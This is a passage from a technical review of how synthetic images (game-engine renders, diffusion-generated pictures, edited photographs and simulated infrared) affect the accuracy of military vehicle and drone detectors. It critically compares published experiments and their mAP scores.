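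TNO's detectors scored about 34 after training on rendered images alone, although they had to distinguish 15 vehicle types, several of them very similar. Earlier training probably explains part of the difference. TNO's Mask R-CNN had already been trained to detect objects on COCO, while the Korean detector started from a network trained on ImageNet to classify images but not to locate objects in them. TNO's test photographs were also mostly close-ups, whereas many of the soldiers in the Korean test are small and partly blend into trees.

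### The score of 99.2 on synthetic images

Jeong and colleagues also report an mAP of 99.2 for a detector trained and tested on synthetic images. This figure may not use the same metric or detector as the 5.8, so the difference between them may not reflect a drop in performance alone. Alongside the 99.2, the team reports 88.8 for training and testing on real photographs, which matches neither the 46.2 nor the 80.4 in the main results. The team doesn't say which detector or overlap threshold produced the 88.8.

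The team's breakdown of the data also lists every synthetic image as a training image, with no separate synthetic test set. If the test frames came from the same camera runs as the training frames, a detector could score close to 100 by memorizing the scenes. The drop from synthetic to real tests is large, but its exact size is unclear. The synthetic-trained detector's shortfall against the detector trained on real images is more reliable, because both have the same design and were tested on the same images.

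### Unlabelled photographs, class names and boxes

The team then tested whether domain adaptation could improve the poor results from synthetic training. The methods differ in how much information they require about the 600 real training photographs.

| Information about the real photographs | Detector or method | mAP | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | Faster R-CNN | 5.8 | 15.3 |
| Images without labels | Four methods | 4.3–4.6 | 10.6–13.8 |
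| Names of the classes in each image | H2FA R-CNN | 40.4 | 73.3 |
| Names and boxes | EfficientDet | 27.3 | 50.4 |
| Names and boxes | Faster R-CNN | 51.5 | 80.1 |
| Names and boxes | YOLOv8x | 56.2 | 84.5 |

The four methods for unlabelled photographs use two copies of a detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher marks the objects it detects in the real photographs, and the student trains on those guesses and on the labelled synthetic images. The teacher's settings then move slowly towards the student's. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) explain in *Align and Distill* that the quality of the early guesses depends largely on how well the first teacher performs on unfamiliar images. A teacher that finds almost nothing in real photographs, like the Korean one, gives the student mostly wrong answers.

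The comparison was unequal, so the scores do not show that unlabelled photographs make a detector worse. The four methods used an older network, VGG-16, that started from random weights, while the detector that scored 5.8 used ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet. Kay and colleagues found that such differences can matter more than the choice of adaptation method. On street scenes, a detector with a newer network and no adaptation beat every adapted detector built on VGG.

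Kay and colleagues also compared methods using identical networks and settings. They trained detectors to find cars in video-game images and tested them on images of real streets. None of five earlier adaptation methods, including two that Jeong and colleagues used, beat a detector trained only on the game images, but a new method from Kay's team did. So even if the networks in the Korean test had been the same, unlabelled photographs would probably have helped little, though a better method and a stronger starting detector might change that.

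A fifth method, meant for partly labelled data, scored 8.3 with "5%" supervision and 6.2 with "100%". Jeong and colleagues don't specify which labels these percentages count. The percentages more likely refer to the synthetic images than to the real photographs, because using labels on all the real photographs should have brought the score close to the 46.2 from ordinary training on real images.

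Naming the classes in each photograph had a far larger effect. For a picture of a tank, H2FA R-CNN receives the word "tank" but no box. It learns boxes from the synthetic images and is trained to produce similar internal features for synthetic and real images, both for the whole picture and for each candidate object. It scored 40.4, only six points below Faster R-CNN trained on real boxes. This would save a lot of work, since naming what is in a photograph is much quicker than drawing a box around every soldier. But the team did not run the method without synthetic images, so it is unclear how much those images contributed.

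### Clues that come from the web datasets

The class labels may have been unusually informative because each class of photographs came from a different dataset. Photographs in one dataset often share a source, a typical background or the same image compression, so a network could learn to recognise the tank dataset instead of tanks. This shortcut would still work on the test photographs, which come from the same six datasets. It would raise the score of every method that learned from labelled real photographs, but not the score of a detector trained only on synthetic images.

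Labelling habits could widen the gap further. The people who labelled the tank dataset may have left soldiers near the tanks unmarked. If a detector correctly found one of those soldiers, the detection would count as a false alarm, whereas a detector trained on the same dataset would have learned to ignore them.

Jeong and colleagues did not test for either effect. They could hide the objects in the photographs and check whether a network still predicts the correct class, much as Shaya did with MSTAR radar images. The shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because recognising a dataset helps a detector classify an object but not find its edges.

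The test set is also small. The mAP50 weights all six classes equally, so detecting one more of the 28 artillery pieces can raise it by about 0.6 points. The differences among the four methods for unlabelled photographs are therefore too small to be meaningful, but the jump from 5.8 to 40.4 cannot be due to chance.

### Game images tested on drone footage from Ukraine

Other experiments suggest that near-total failure is common but avoidable. In *ST1.0* (2026), Wu, Lian and colleagues from a Chinese army academy trained tank detectors on three synthetic sets of 1,600 images each. One set came from the academy's own simulator, one from Arma 3, and one mainly from other games, such as War Thunder and World of Tanks. They tested the detectors on 1,000 drone images of tanks from the war in Ukraine. The table gives average precision at the strict thresholds for three of their detectors.

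| Synthetic training images | Average tank size in pixels | Cascade R-CNN | YOLOv10 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own simulator | 55 × 40 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| Arma 3 | 84 × 73 | 6.9 | 14.6 | 28.5 |
| Other games | 212 × 131 | 20.5 | 23.2 | 37.4 |
| All three sets | – | 17.0 | 29.3 | 42.3 |

The academy's own simulator produced scores as low as the Korean ones, while RT-DETR reached 42.3 after training on all three sets. A poor score from one synthetic dataset and one detector is therefore weak evidence about game images in general. Even so, detectors trained on the three sets separately averaged 72.7 on synthetic tests and only 17.2 on the combat images.

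Wu and colleagues attribute the best set's results to greater realism and a more suitable size and number of tanks per image. These properties changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Size may matter a good deal, since tanks in the combat images averaged 225 by 187 pixels, close to the size of those in the best set. A developer can correct tanks that appear too small just by moving the virtual camera closer.

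RT-DETR did best, but perhaps not because it is a transformer. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that DETR, an earlier detector in the same family, performs comparatively poorly on unfamiliar kinds of image. The Chinese task was easier in one respect, because the detectors only had to find tanks, not distinguish them from other classes. Wu and colleagues trained no detector on real combat images, so it is unknown how far their detectors fall short of ones trained on such images.

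Wu and colleagues also discuss an earlier study, *Operationally Relevant Artificial Training for Machine Learning* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND. It used 640 synthetic training images, and they summarise its results on real aerial images as close to zero.

*Fine-Tuning Yolov8 for Accurate Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection with Digital Twin Simulation* reports the opposite result, with drone detectors trained only on synthetic images beating those trained only on real ones. Duality AI, a simulation company with a commercial interest in that finding, did the work with a US Army programme office. The paper also stresses that real images of the relevant drones are scarce, so the real training set may have been poor.

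### The West Point experiment

Felter and colleagues collected 508 real training images, mostly drone views of tanks in Ukraine. They made 1,254 synthetic images from Unreal Engine videos, some their own and some from YouTube. They generated another 810 with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, using descriptions written by ChatGPT. They discarded pictures with obvious errors but kept some in which the tanks had no main gun.

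They trained a small YOLOv5 detector to find only tanks and tested it on 183 real images. The metric they report is equivalent to mAP50.

| Training | Unreal Engine images | Stable Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|
| Real and synthetic mixed | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 71.6 | 69.5 |

The team reports that the best results were roughly 10 per cent better than those from real images alone. This could mean ten points, in which case the detector trained only on real images would have scored about 61, or a tenth of the original score, in which case it would have scored about 65. Training on synthetic images after real ones did not significantly improve results, probably because the detector adapted to the synthetic style and lost some of what it had learned from real images.

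The gain may be partly due to longer training. Every detector went through its training set 300 times, but the mixed Unreal set was about three and a half times as large as the real one, so the detector trained on it processed far more images. The scores also do not establish that Unreal Engine is better than Stable Diffusion. The difference is only two points, the Unreal set was larger, and Stable Diffusion usually did better on a second set of 193 real images.

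The West Point and Korean findings are compatible. Felter and colleagues measured the effect of adding synthetic images to several hundred real ones, while the Korean score of 5.8 came from training on synthetic images alone. The West Point detectors trained only on synthetic images also did poorly, and the team concluded that such images cannot yet replace real photographs.

In a Korean experiment similar to West Point's, Jeong and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on synthetic images and then on real ones. This raised its mAP from 46.2 to 51.5, a gain of 11 per cent, but did not improve its mAP50, the measure closest to West Point's. The synthetic images therefore seem to have helped the detector place its boxes more precisely rather than find more objects. Only artillery, the class with the fewest synthetic examples, scored lower, but it had just 28 test objects, so the drop could be due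 to chance.

Neither team varied the number of real photographs, so their results cannot show whether game-engine scenes, like TNO's rendered vehicles, help more when an army has only a handful of real photographs.

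## Training images made by diffusion models

Diffusion models can make training pictures without a virtual scene or a 3D model. But general-purpose models have learned little about particular military vehicles, and some of the Stable Diffusion tanks in the West Point experiment had no main gun. For the April 2026 study in which TNO also tested its rendered pictures, it first trained a diffusion model on a few photographs of each of its 15 vehicle types. With eight photographs per type, adding the generated pictures raised a detector's mAP50 by 8 points, a little over half the gain from adding rendered pictures.

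### How a diffusion model makes a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to captioned images and have a network predict the noise. If $x_0$ is the original image and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $a_t$ falls from almost 1 (a clean image) to almost 0 (pure noise) as $t$ rises. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this a few dozen times. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same description.

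The text influences every step. Developers leave out some captions during training, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. When generating a picture, the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{no text}} + g\,(\epsilon_{\text{text}} - \epsilon_{\text{no text}})$$

A larger $g$ makes the images match the description more closely but reduces their variety. FLUX.1, the model in TNO's experiment, uses a variant of this method that takes a more direct path from noise to image and needs fewer steps.

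Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI*, explain that well-known diffusion models were trained on billions of captioned web images but lack specific knowledge of military subjects. Such a model can draw a convincing four-wheeled reconnaissance vehicle but cannot reliably draw a particular one, such as the Fennek.

### Teaching the model a vehicle with LoRA

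Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to add that knowledge. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of its layers. If the weights of a layer form a matrix $W$, the corrected layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. In a layer with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 outputs, $W$ contains 9 million numbers. At TNO's setting, a "rank" of 32, $B$ and $A$ together contain only 192,000, about 2 per cent as many.

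For the April 2026 study, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a separate LoRA for each vehicle type, using either 8 or 24 photographs. One language model captioned the photographs, and another wrote new descriptions with different weather, terrain and activity. FLUX.1 then generated 150 pictures of each type. Training took 2,000 steps with one photograph per step, so with eight photographs, each was used about 250 times. This repetition may cause a LoRA to learn accidental features, such as one unit's paint scheme, as part of the vehicle type.

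### Fixing the pose with ControlNet

The model often produced images with the wrong viewpoint. One description specified a Boxer troop carrier in a front three-quarter view, partly hidden behind boulders, but the model did not consistently reproduce either the view or the concealment. Many other images showed the vehicle from the front or slightly to one side, whatever viewpoint the text specified.

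ControlNet lets the developer control outline and pose directly. It adds a trainable copy of part of the diffusion network, which receives a guide image and adjusts the output of the unchanged original at each step. TNO's guide images were edge maps, line drawings that a program extracted from TNO's Blender renders. The edges fixed the vehicle's shape, position and heading, while the LoRA and the text prompt determined its surface and surroundings. Unlike plain diffusion, this method needs a 3D model.

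### Results on real photographs

The team trained the detector RF-DETR on combinations of real, generated and rendered images, and tested it on TNO's usual test set of 449 web photographs. The table gives the average mAP50 over three runs.

| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Diffusion only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Diffusion with ControlNet only | 52.9 | 55.8 |
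| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and diffusion | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and diffusion with ControlNet | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, diffusion and rendered | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, diffusion with ControlNet, and rendered | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Detectors trained only on diffusion images scored far higher than those trained only on rendered ones, but the diffusion model had already learned from 8 or 24 real photographs of each vehicle, while the rendered images used none. A fairer comparison is with a detector trained directly on those photographs. With eight photographs per type, that detector scored 62.9, 14 points more than one trained on 150 images generated from them. With 24 photographs per type, the difference was 25 points.

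When the training set already included real and rendered pictures, adding plain diffusion images gained only 1.3 points with eight photographs per type and 0.5 with 24. Adding ControlNet images instead gained about five points with eight photographs per type. This gain is surprising because the ControlNet edge maps came from the same rendered pictures and so contained no new poses. The improvement probably came from more realistic surfaces, lighting and backgrounds. Longer training may also have contributed, since the detector went through every training set 80 times and so trained for longer on the larger combined sets.

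The best combination of synthetic pictures and eight photographs of each vehicle scored 82.7, almost the same as 24 photographs alone. Adding the synthetic pictures therefore helped about as much as adding 16 photographs of each vehicle. These counts exclude the extra photographs used to choose the best version of each detector.

Controlling the pose with ControlNet made no clear difference with 24 photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest this is because the diffusion model tends to generate close, frontal views, which suit the mostly close-up test photographs. Drone images show vehicles from above and behind, so they would be a better test of how much pose control helps.

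### What a generated picture can add

A diffusion model can show a familiar vehicle in snow, dust or evening light, but the picture contains no new measurement of the vehicle. Everything in it comes from the photographs used to train the LoRA, the model's original training images, any guide image, and random noise. If no photograph shows the back of a new launcher, the model fills in a plausible back based on other vehicles.

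A good 3D model includes the sides of a vehicle that the photographs miss. This probably explains why rendered pictures helped more than plain diffusion images when combined with real ones, even though the rendered pictures did much worse alone. Fokkinga and colleagues also attribute the difference to better coverage of shapes and viewpoints. But a 3D model of an opponent's vehicle known only from a few parade photographs would be partly guesswork.

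### Pictures that do not match their labels

In the April study, each generated picture took its class label from the LoRA that produced it. A separate detector drew the box around the vehicle but did not check its type. If the LoRA for the six-wheeled Fuchs produces a vehicle with eight wheels, like a Boxer, the picture still enters training labeled as a Fuchs. The detector trained on these pictures then learns to ignore the number of wheels, one of the features that distinguish the two vehicles.

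*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a review for the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, describes wrong numbers of axles and wrongly proportioned launchers as typical errors in generated military vehicles. It adds that edge guidance such as ControlNet makes these errors less likely. However, edges taken from a crude 3D model would give the generated vehicle a crude outline.

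Nobody appears to have published a count of how often generated military vehicles have the wrong turret, wheels or hull for their label. Fokkinga and colleagues inspected the boxes and found them well placed, but report no error rate for vehicle types. Two other TNO studies counted visible faults in edited images:

- Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used diffusion models to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles. They flagged about 10 per cent of the results as faulty, including vehicles whose gun barrel had grown or disappeared.
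- Snel, Eker and colleagues (2025), in *Data augmentation for vehicle detection with diffusion-based object inpainting*, inserted civilian vehicles into drone images. About 1 picture in 25 had distorted shapes, missing parts or blurred textures, or 1 in 50 after they trained the model on drone footage.

Removing the faulty pictures did not consistently improve Stein and colleagues' detectors, which is mildly reassuring about obvious faults at this rate. The result is weaker evidence about a subtly wrong wheel arrangement. A reviewer looking for broken pictures could easily miss that error, and it could appear in most pictures of a vehicle if the LoRA has learned the arrangement wrongly.

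The usual quality score for generated images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so it can miss images that don't match their labels. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the everyday images used to train diffusion models, then used a separate classifier to identify the objects in the generated images. As the share of wrong labels rose, the generated images matched the requested class much less often, but FID stayed fairly stable. A similar classifier could check generated vehicles, but a developer with eight photographs of each type would struggle to train a reliable one.

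### Evidence against generic generated images

Meier warns that synthetic images can also make recognition software worse. He cites an experiment by Hennicke and colleagues in which training on Stable Diffusion images gave poorer results than comparable training on real images, even after the researchers modified the method. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images did consistently worse than those trained on real images taken directly from LAION-2B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion.

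Geng's result suggests that developers should search large web collections for real photographs of a vehicle before generating any. It is consistent with TNO's gains, which came from adding generated images to real ones. In both experiments, generated images did worse than real photographs when used as a replacement. The 2025 review by Fokkinga and colleagues cites a similar success outside the military field, in which adding many generated images to ImageNet's real photographs produced a record classification score.

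Descriptions alone can also produce the wrong object. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) reports that class names with more than one meaning cause such errors, and that giving the model a real example image as well as the name reduces them. This risk applies to TNO's list, where the Leopard and the Boxer share their names with animals.

### Adding camouflage to real photographs

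Editing a real photograph keeps most of the vehicle's true appearance. Stein and colleagues, from TNO and Radboud University, started with 24 photographs of each of the 15 vehicle types without camouflage. They used two image-editing models, Qwen and FLUX.2, to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. They also tried drawing black bars across the photographs. The table gives mAP on real photographs of up to seven of the types when edited pictures made up a quarter of the training data.

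| Added to the real photographs | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral | All camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| FLUX.2 edits | 87.3 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen edits with LoRA | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 67.5 |

Qwen's edits recovered 13 of the 30 points lost to camouflage. Black bars recovered nearly six, so part of the benefit came from training the detector to recognise partly hidden vehicles, which does not require realistic images. Realistic foliage still helped much more. Multi-spectral covers are rare in general image collections, and neither model drew them convincingly from a description. With a LoRA trained on 14 real examples, the score returned to about the level reached without edited pictures, and it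 rose to 79.8 when edited pictures made up half of the training data.

The edits also damaged information about the vehicles. Training only on edited pictures lowered the score on uncamouflaged vehicles from 86.6 to 72.4 with Qwen and to 28.4 with FLUX.2, although every picture had begun as a real photograph. FLUX.2 tended to draw camouflage more sharply than the rest of the photograph, but blurring its pictures to remove the difference hardly helped.

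### Inserting vehicles into drone images

To test inpainting, Snel and colleagues took 1,000 frames of drone video, which contained 27,447 labelled cars but only 2,192 vans, 1,036 trucks and 417 buses. They used the diffusion model AnyDoor to replace a large vehicle in a frame, such as a car, with a van, truck or bus copied from another frame. The table shows the change in average precision, at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25, when they added five inserted vehicles for every real one of the same type. "Adapted" means they first trained AnyDoor on the drone video.

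| Inserted type | AnyDoor | Change for that type | Change across all four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Original | +4.2 | +1.9 |
| Bus | Adapted | +3.9 | +2.1 |
| Truck | Original | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Truck | Adapted | +5.9 | +2.8 |
| Van | Original | +0.3 | −2.0 |
| Van | Adapted | +4.5 | −0.5 |

Snel and colleagues conclude that adapting AnyDoor brought limited benefit, but their figures for trucks and vans suggest otherwise. They expect adaptation to matter more for military vehicles, which are rarer in AnyDoor's original training data. In a trial for the 2025 review, the unadapted model inserted a military vehicle but changed some of its features.

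Inserting more vans helped only up to a point. With 20 inserted vans for every real one, the score across all types fell by 7 to 8 points, probably in part because the team reused the same 1,000 backgrounds. Inserting vans also raised the share of cars that the detector mistook for vans, from 2 to 6 per cent in the five-to-one test. Where cars outnumber vans by twelve to one, those extra mistakes would produce about one false van for every two real ones. Inserting army lorries could similarly lead a detector to report civilian lorries as military.

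Outpainting keeps a real vehicle and generates its surroundings. This avoids giving the vehicle the wrong wheels or turret, but adds no new views of it. Kazemi, Fatima and colleagues (2026) report that outpainted images increased correct detections of under-represented vehicle classes by up to about 50 per cent.

### Translating visible images into infrared

Armed forces have far more visible-light drone images than infrared ones, and a diffusion model can translate visible images into infrared. The objects should stay in place, so the original bounding boxes should still apply. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained several translation models on matching visible and infrared images from three drone collections. They then translated visible images from two other collections, Kust4K and VTUAV, and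 trained a vehicle detector on the results together with real infrared images from the first three. VTUAV was the harder test because its drones flew much lower, at 5 to 20 metres. The table gives the detector's mAP on real infrared images from Kust4K and VTUAV.

| Added training images | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Visible, in colour | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Visible, in greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
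| Translated by Stable Diffusion with ControlNet | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Greyscale and translated | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Translated by FLUX.2 with LoRA | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Converting the photographs to greyscale, which takes almost no effort, gave most of the benefit on Kust4K. The detector had already trained on real infrared images of vehicles, so it mainly lacked the new collection's scenes, viewpoints and object sizes. Translation added more on VTUAV, especially when the team produced each image in three styles, one for each of the original infrared collections. That raised the VTUAV score from 37.3 to 40.6. Even the best combinations scored well below a detector trained on real infrared images from the same collection.

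Adding images from the FLUX.2 translator made the detector perform worse than adding no translated images. The translator sometimes moved vehicles, so the original bounding boxes no longer fit them, and a shift of a few pixels matters for small objects. The ControlNet version kept vehicles in place because the visible image guided each step of generation.

No translator can recover temperatures from a visible image alone. A photograph of a parked lorry does not show whether its engine has been running, and the same lorry may appear brighter or darker than the road in infrared. The translator can only reproduce heat patterns common in its training images, whereas a physical simulation lets the developer set the engine's temperature.

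## Simulated heat signatures for infrared cameras

A thermal camera records the radiation that warm surfaces give off, so a simulator has to model the temperature of each part of a vehicle as well as its shape. Researchers often skip the temperature calculation and give each surface a plausible brightness instead. These rough images have still helped detectors that also trained on real infrared images. In a study by the Alan Turing Institute in London and the US Army Research Laboratory, adding them raised a detector's mAP50 on unfamiliar views of vehicles from 90.0 to 94.6, and changing two of the 3D models then raised it to 96.1.

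### What a thermal simulation has to calculate

The temperature of a surface depends on the heat flowing into and out of it. Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues give the balance in *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024):

$$C\rho h\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q_{\text{internal}} + Q_{\text{sun}} + Q_{\text{surroundings}} + Q_{\text{air}}$$

The left side is the rate at which the temperature *T* changes, multiplied by the heat needed to warm the surface layer by one degree. That heat depends on the material's specific heat *C*, its density ρ and the layer's depth *h*. The terms on the right are the heat arriving from the engine and other internal sources, from sunlight, from the ground and sky, and from the air. Each of the last two is negative when the surface loses heat through that exchange. Wind increases the exchange with the air, and paint affects how much sunlight the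 surface absorbs.

Because the equation gives a rate of change, a vehicle's present temperature depends on its recent past. Suppose a steel surface loses 15 watts per square metre for every degree it is warmer than its surroundings. A car panel 1 mm thick then cools halfway to the temperature of its surroundings in about 3 minutes, while armour 1 cm thick takes about 30. The simulation therefore needs inputs for how long the vehicle drove, when it stopped and the weather over that time.

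The next step is to convert temperature into radiation. At wavelength λ, a surface emits

$$L = \varepsilon\,\frac{c_1}{\lambda^5}\,\frac{1}{e^{c_2/\lambda T}-1}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are physical constants and *T* is in kelvin. The emissivity ε is the fraction of the radiation that a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. An engine cover at 47 °C emits about 2.1 times as much as ground at 27 °C with the same emissivity at a wavelength of 4 micrometres, but only 1.35 times as much at 10 micrometres. Mid-wave cameras work at 3 to 5 micrometres and long-wave cameras at 8 to 14, so an image computed for one type has the wrong contrast for the other.

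Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb some of the radiation on its way to the camera. Many simulators estimate this loss with MODTRAN, an atmospheric model that the US Air Force helped to develop. The camera's automatic gain control then stretches the range of heat in view across the available shades of grey, so a fire at the edge of the picture can make a tank look darker although the tank's temperature hasn't changed.

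### The DSIAC videos and the missing side views

In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), Mital, Malzard and colleagues used a collection of visible and mid-wave infrared videos that the US Army's night-vision laboratory recorded in 2006. The Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC) distributes the collection with weather records and the temperature difference between each target and its background. Upadhyay and colleagues report that it contains more than 600,000 images.

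Mital and colleagues used night-time infrared videos of eight vehicles at 1,000 to 2,000 metres. Six were Soviet designs, including the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 troop carrier and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, and two were a pickup truck and a sport utility vehicle (SUV). In each video, a vehicle drives in a rough circle in front of a fixed camera.

Neighbouring frames in these videos are almost identical. Earlier researchers often split the frames at random or took every tenth one for training, so their test images were nearly the same as their training images. Mital and colleagues instead split the frames by the vehicle's heading. They trained on 9,000 real images of the front or rear, within 20 degrees of straight on, and tested on real images of the sides. They then added 9,000 synthetic images of the sides to the training set.

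The team made the synthetic images by placing free 3D models from the internet in the Unity game engine. They adjusted by hand how strongly each surface glowed and reflected until its brightness roughly matched the real videos, then blurred the result as a lens would. They did not calculate heat flow, and because they used only night images, they did not have to model the effects of sunlight. They also had real footage of the same vehicles to match, which an army modelling an unfamiliar vehicle would not have.

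### How the explanations work

The team used SHAP to find out which parts of a picture the detector relied on. SHAP hides different parts and records how the detector's score changes. For example, a picture of a BTR-70 might score 0.9 for that class with the whole vehicle visible, 0.5 with only the exhaust visible, 0.3 with only the hull visible, and 0.1 with both hidden. Revealing the exhaust first adds 0.4 to the score, and revealing it after the hull adds 0.6. The exhaust's contribution is the average of these, 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.3 for the hull. A real picture has too many parts to try every combination, so the team used 1,000 random masks per image and combined the results from 50 images into a map.

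The researchers investigated why the detector mistook SUVs for BTR-70s by comparing three maps, one each for correctly identified SUVs, correctly identified BTR-70s and the mistakes. An area that mattered for both the BTR-70s and the mistakes, and looked similar in both, was a "common feature" that caused confusion. An area that mattered only for correctly identified SUVs was a "unique feature".

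The maps showed that the mistake came from the SUV's warm bonnet, which resembled the BTR-70's hot exhaust when the two vehicles faced roughly opposite directions. When the detector identified an SUV correctly, it relied more on the rear of the vehicle. In the synthetic images, the SUV's body was too shiny and had bright and dark bands that the real one lacked. After the researchers made the surface duller, the number of SUVs mistaken for BTR-70s fell from 57 to 24.

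The detector also confused the ZSU-23-4's hot engine panel with the BTR-70's exhaust, so this time the researchers made the simulation less realistic by darkening the panel. The table gives mAP50 on the real side views for three sizes of the YOLOv8 detector, averaged over three or four training runs.

| Training images | Nano | Small | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 90.0 | – | – |
| Real and original synthetic | 94.6 | 95.6 | 89.6 |
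| With duller SUV | 95.7 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| With darker ZSU-23-4 engine | 95.7 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
| With both changes | 96.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 |

Most of the nano detector's improvement came from adding the original synthetic images, mainly because it then mistook less of the background for vehicles. The two guided changes added another 1.5 points, whereas two training methods designed to focus on difficult examples slightly lowered the score.

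The case for making images less realistic is weaker than the case for correcting the SUV. Darkening the engine added only 0.2 to 0.3 points for the two larger detectors, for which the team reused the changes designed for the nano version. The theory behind it is also doubtful. Mital and colleagues motivate their method with a simple model in which the weight of feature *i* in recognising class A rather than class B is

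$$w_i \propto \text{average strength of } i \text{ in A} - \text{average strength of } i \text{ in B}$$

If A is the BTR-70 and B is the ZSU-23-4, darkening the ZSU-23-4's engine makes a hot patch at the rear a stronger sign of a BTR-70. The detector should then mistake a real ZSU-23-4 with a hot engine for a BTR-70 more often. It did so less often, perhaps because it learned to use other features, such as the turret. Mistakes also became rarer on the side of the vehicle that the team had not changed, so the effect was broader than the maps had suggested.

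A more serious problem is that the researchers used real side views from the test to find the detector's mistakes, then measured the improvement on the same test, so the 1.5-point gain may overstate the benefit on new images. A developer without real side views could not make these maps. Mital and colleagues also report no comparison with changes chosen without the maps, so it is unclear how much the maps helped.

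The test was fairly easy, since a detector that had never seen the sides of these vehicles still scored 90.0. The training and test images came from the same videos and showed the same individual vehicles against similar backgrounds. The team did not train a detector on real side views, so it is unknown how far simulated training falls short of real training.

In another test, 450 real images and 8,550 synthetic ones worked about as well as 9,000 real images. The apparent twentyfold reduction in real images is partly due to the design of the experiment. The synthetic images showed the sides of the targets, which the real training images did not. Also, 450 real images may contain most of the information in all 9,000, because neighbouring frames are so similar.

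### Training without real infrared images

Detectors trained only on simulated infrared images perform much worse. An early example is a 2020 experiment in *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition with Real and Synthetic Infrared Maritime Imagery*, by Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues at Cranfield University and the missile maker MBDA. They produced 972,000 long-wave images of ten ship classes. They made nine versions of each ship with random surface temperatures, and raised its funnel temperatures by an average of 40 degrees. This is a form of domain randomization and doesn't involve calculating heat flow.

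The team tested a detector on real infrared video of a frigate near the shore. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.42, although on its training images its precision was above 0.98 and its recall above 0.92. Adding 8,343 ordinary web photographs of the same ship classes to the training set raised the F-score to 0.50, and randomly altering the brightness of those photographs to imitate infrared raised it to 0.96. Eker and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea, translating visible images into infrared with a generative model.

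The 0.96 shows that the detector could find a ship, but not that it could identify one, because the ship's class didn't count toward the score. The test also contained only one frigate, and the team reported the highest score reached during training, which can be inflated by chance.

Training on simulation alone still falls short. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests of nine detectors on 3,000 real long-wave images of drones. The researchers, from the Estonian company Marduk Technologies and TNO, made 20,000 synthetic images by placing glowing 3D drones in front of backgrounds generated by a diffusion model. For every design except Faster R-CNN, training on these images gave a lower mAP than training on 100 real ones. Faster R-CNN was an exception only because it learned almost nothing from the 100 real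 images, scoring an mAP of 1.2.

Training on the synthetic images first and then on the 100 real ones improved every detector. The best score from this method was 71.3, or 72.3 when the team added pictures of birds to both stages. That difference could be due to chance, since the team trained each version only once.

Liiv and colleagues also found that their simulated drones glowed almost uniformly, while real drones heat unevenly. A measure of sharp changes in brightness was over four times higher for the real drones. The synthetic images did not reproduce automatic gain control either. Target appearance varied considerably even between real collections, because each camera processes heat differently. A hundred real images can teach a detector about this processing, which may be why they help so much.

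A simulator that solves for temperature should produce more realistic hot and cold areas, but these experiments can't show how much that would improve a detector. To measure the effect, researchers could train one detector on images rendered from calculated temperatures and another on images with hand-set brightness, using the same 3D models, then compare both detectors on real day and night images.

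### Commercial simulators and military use

MuSES, a program from the American company ThermoAnalytics, calculates temperatures and, according to the company, accounts for internal heat sources, reflections and the atmosphere. The company says a companion program, CoTherm, can automate the production of millions of labelled images. In *Training Automated Target Recognition Systems with Physics-Based Signature Data*, ThermoAnalytics describes MuSES as the US Army's primary tool for predicting how platforms appear to thermal and other electro-optical sensors and for designing platforms that are hard to detect. It lists several American programmes that MuSES has supported, including the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle and the DDG 1000 destroyer.

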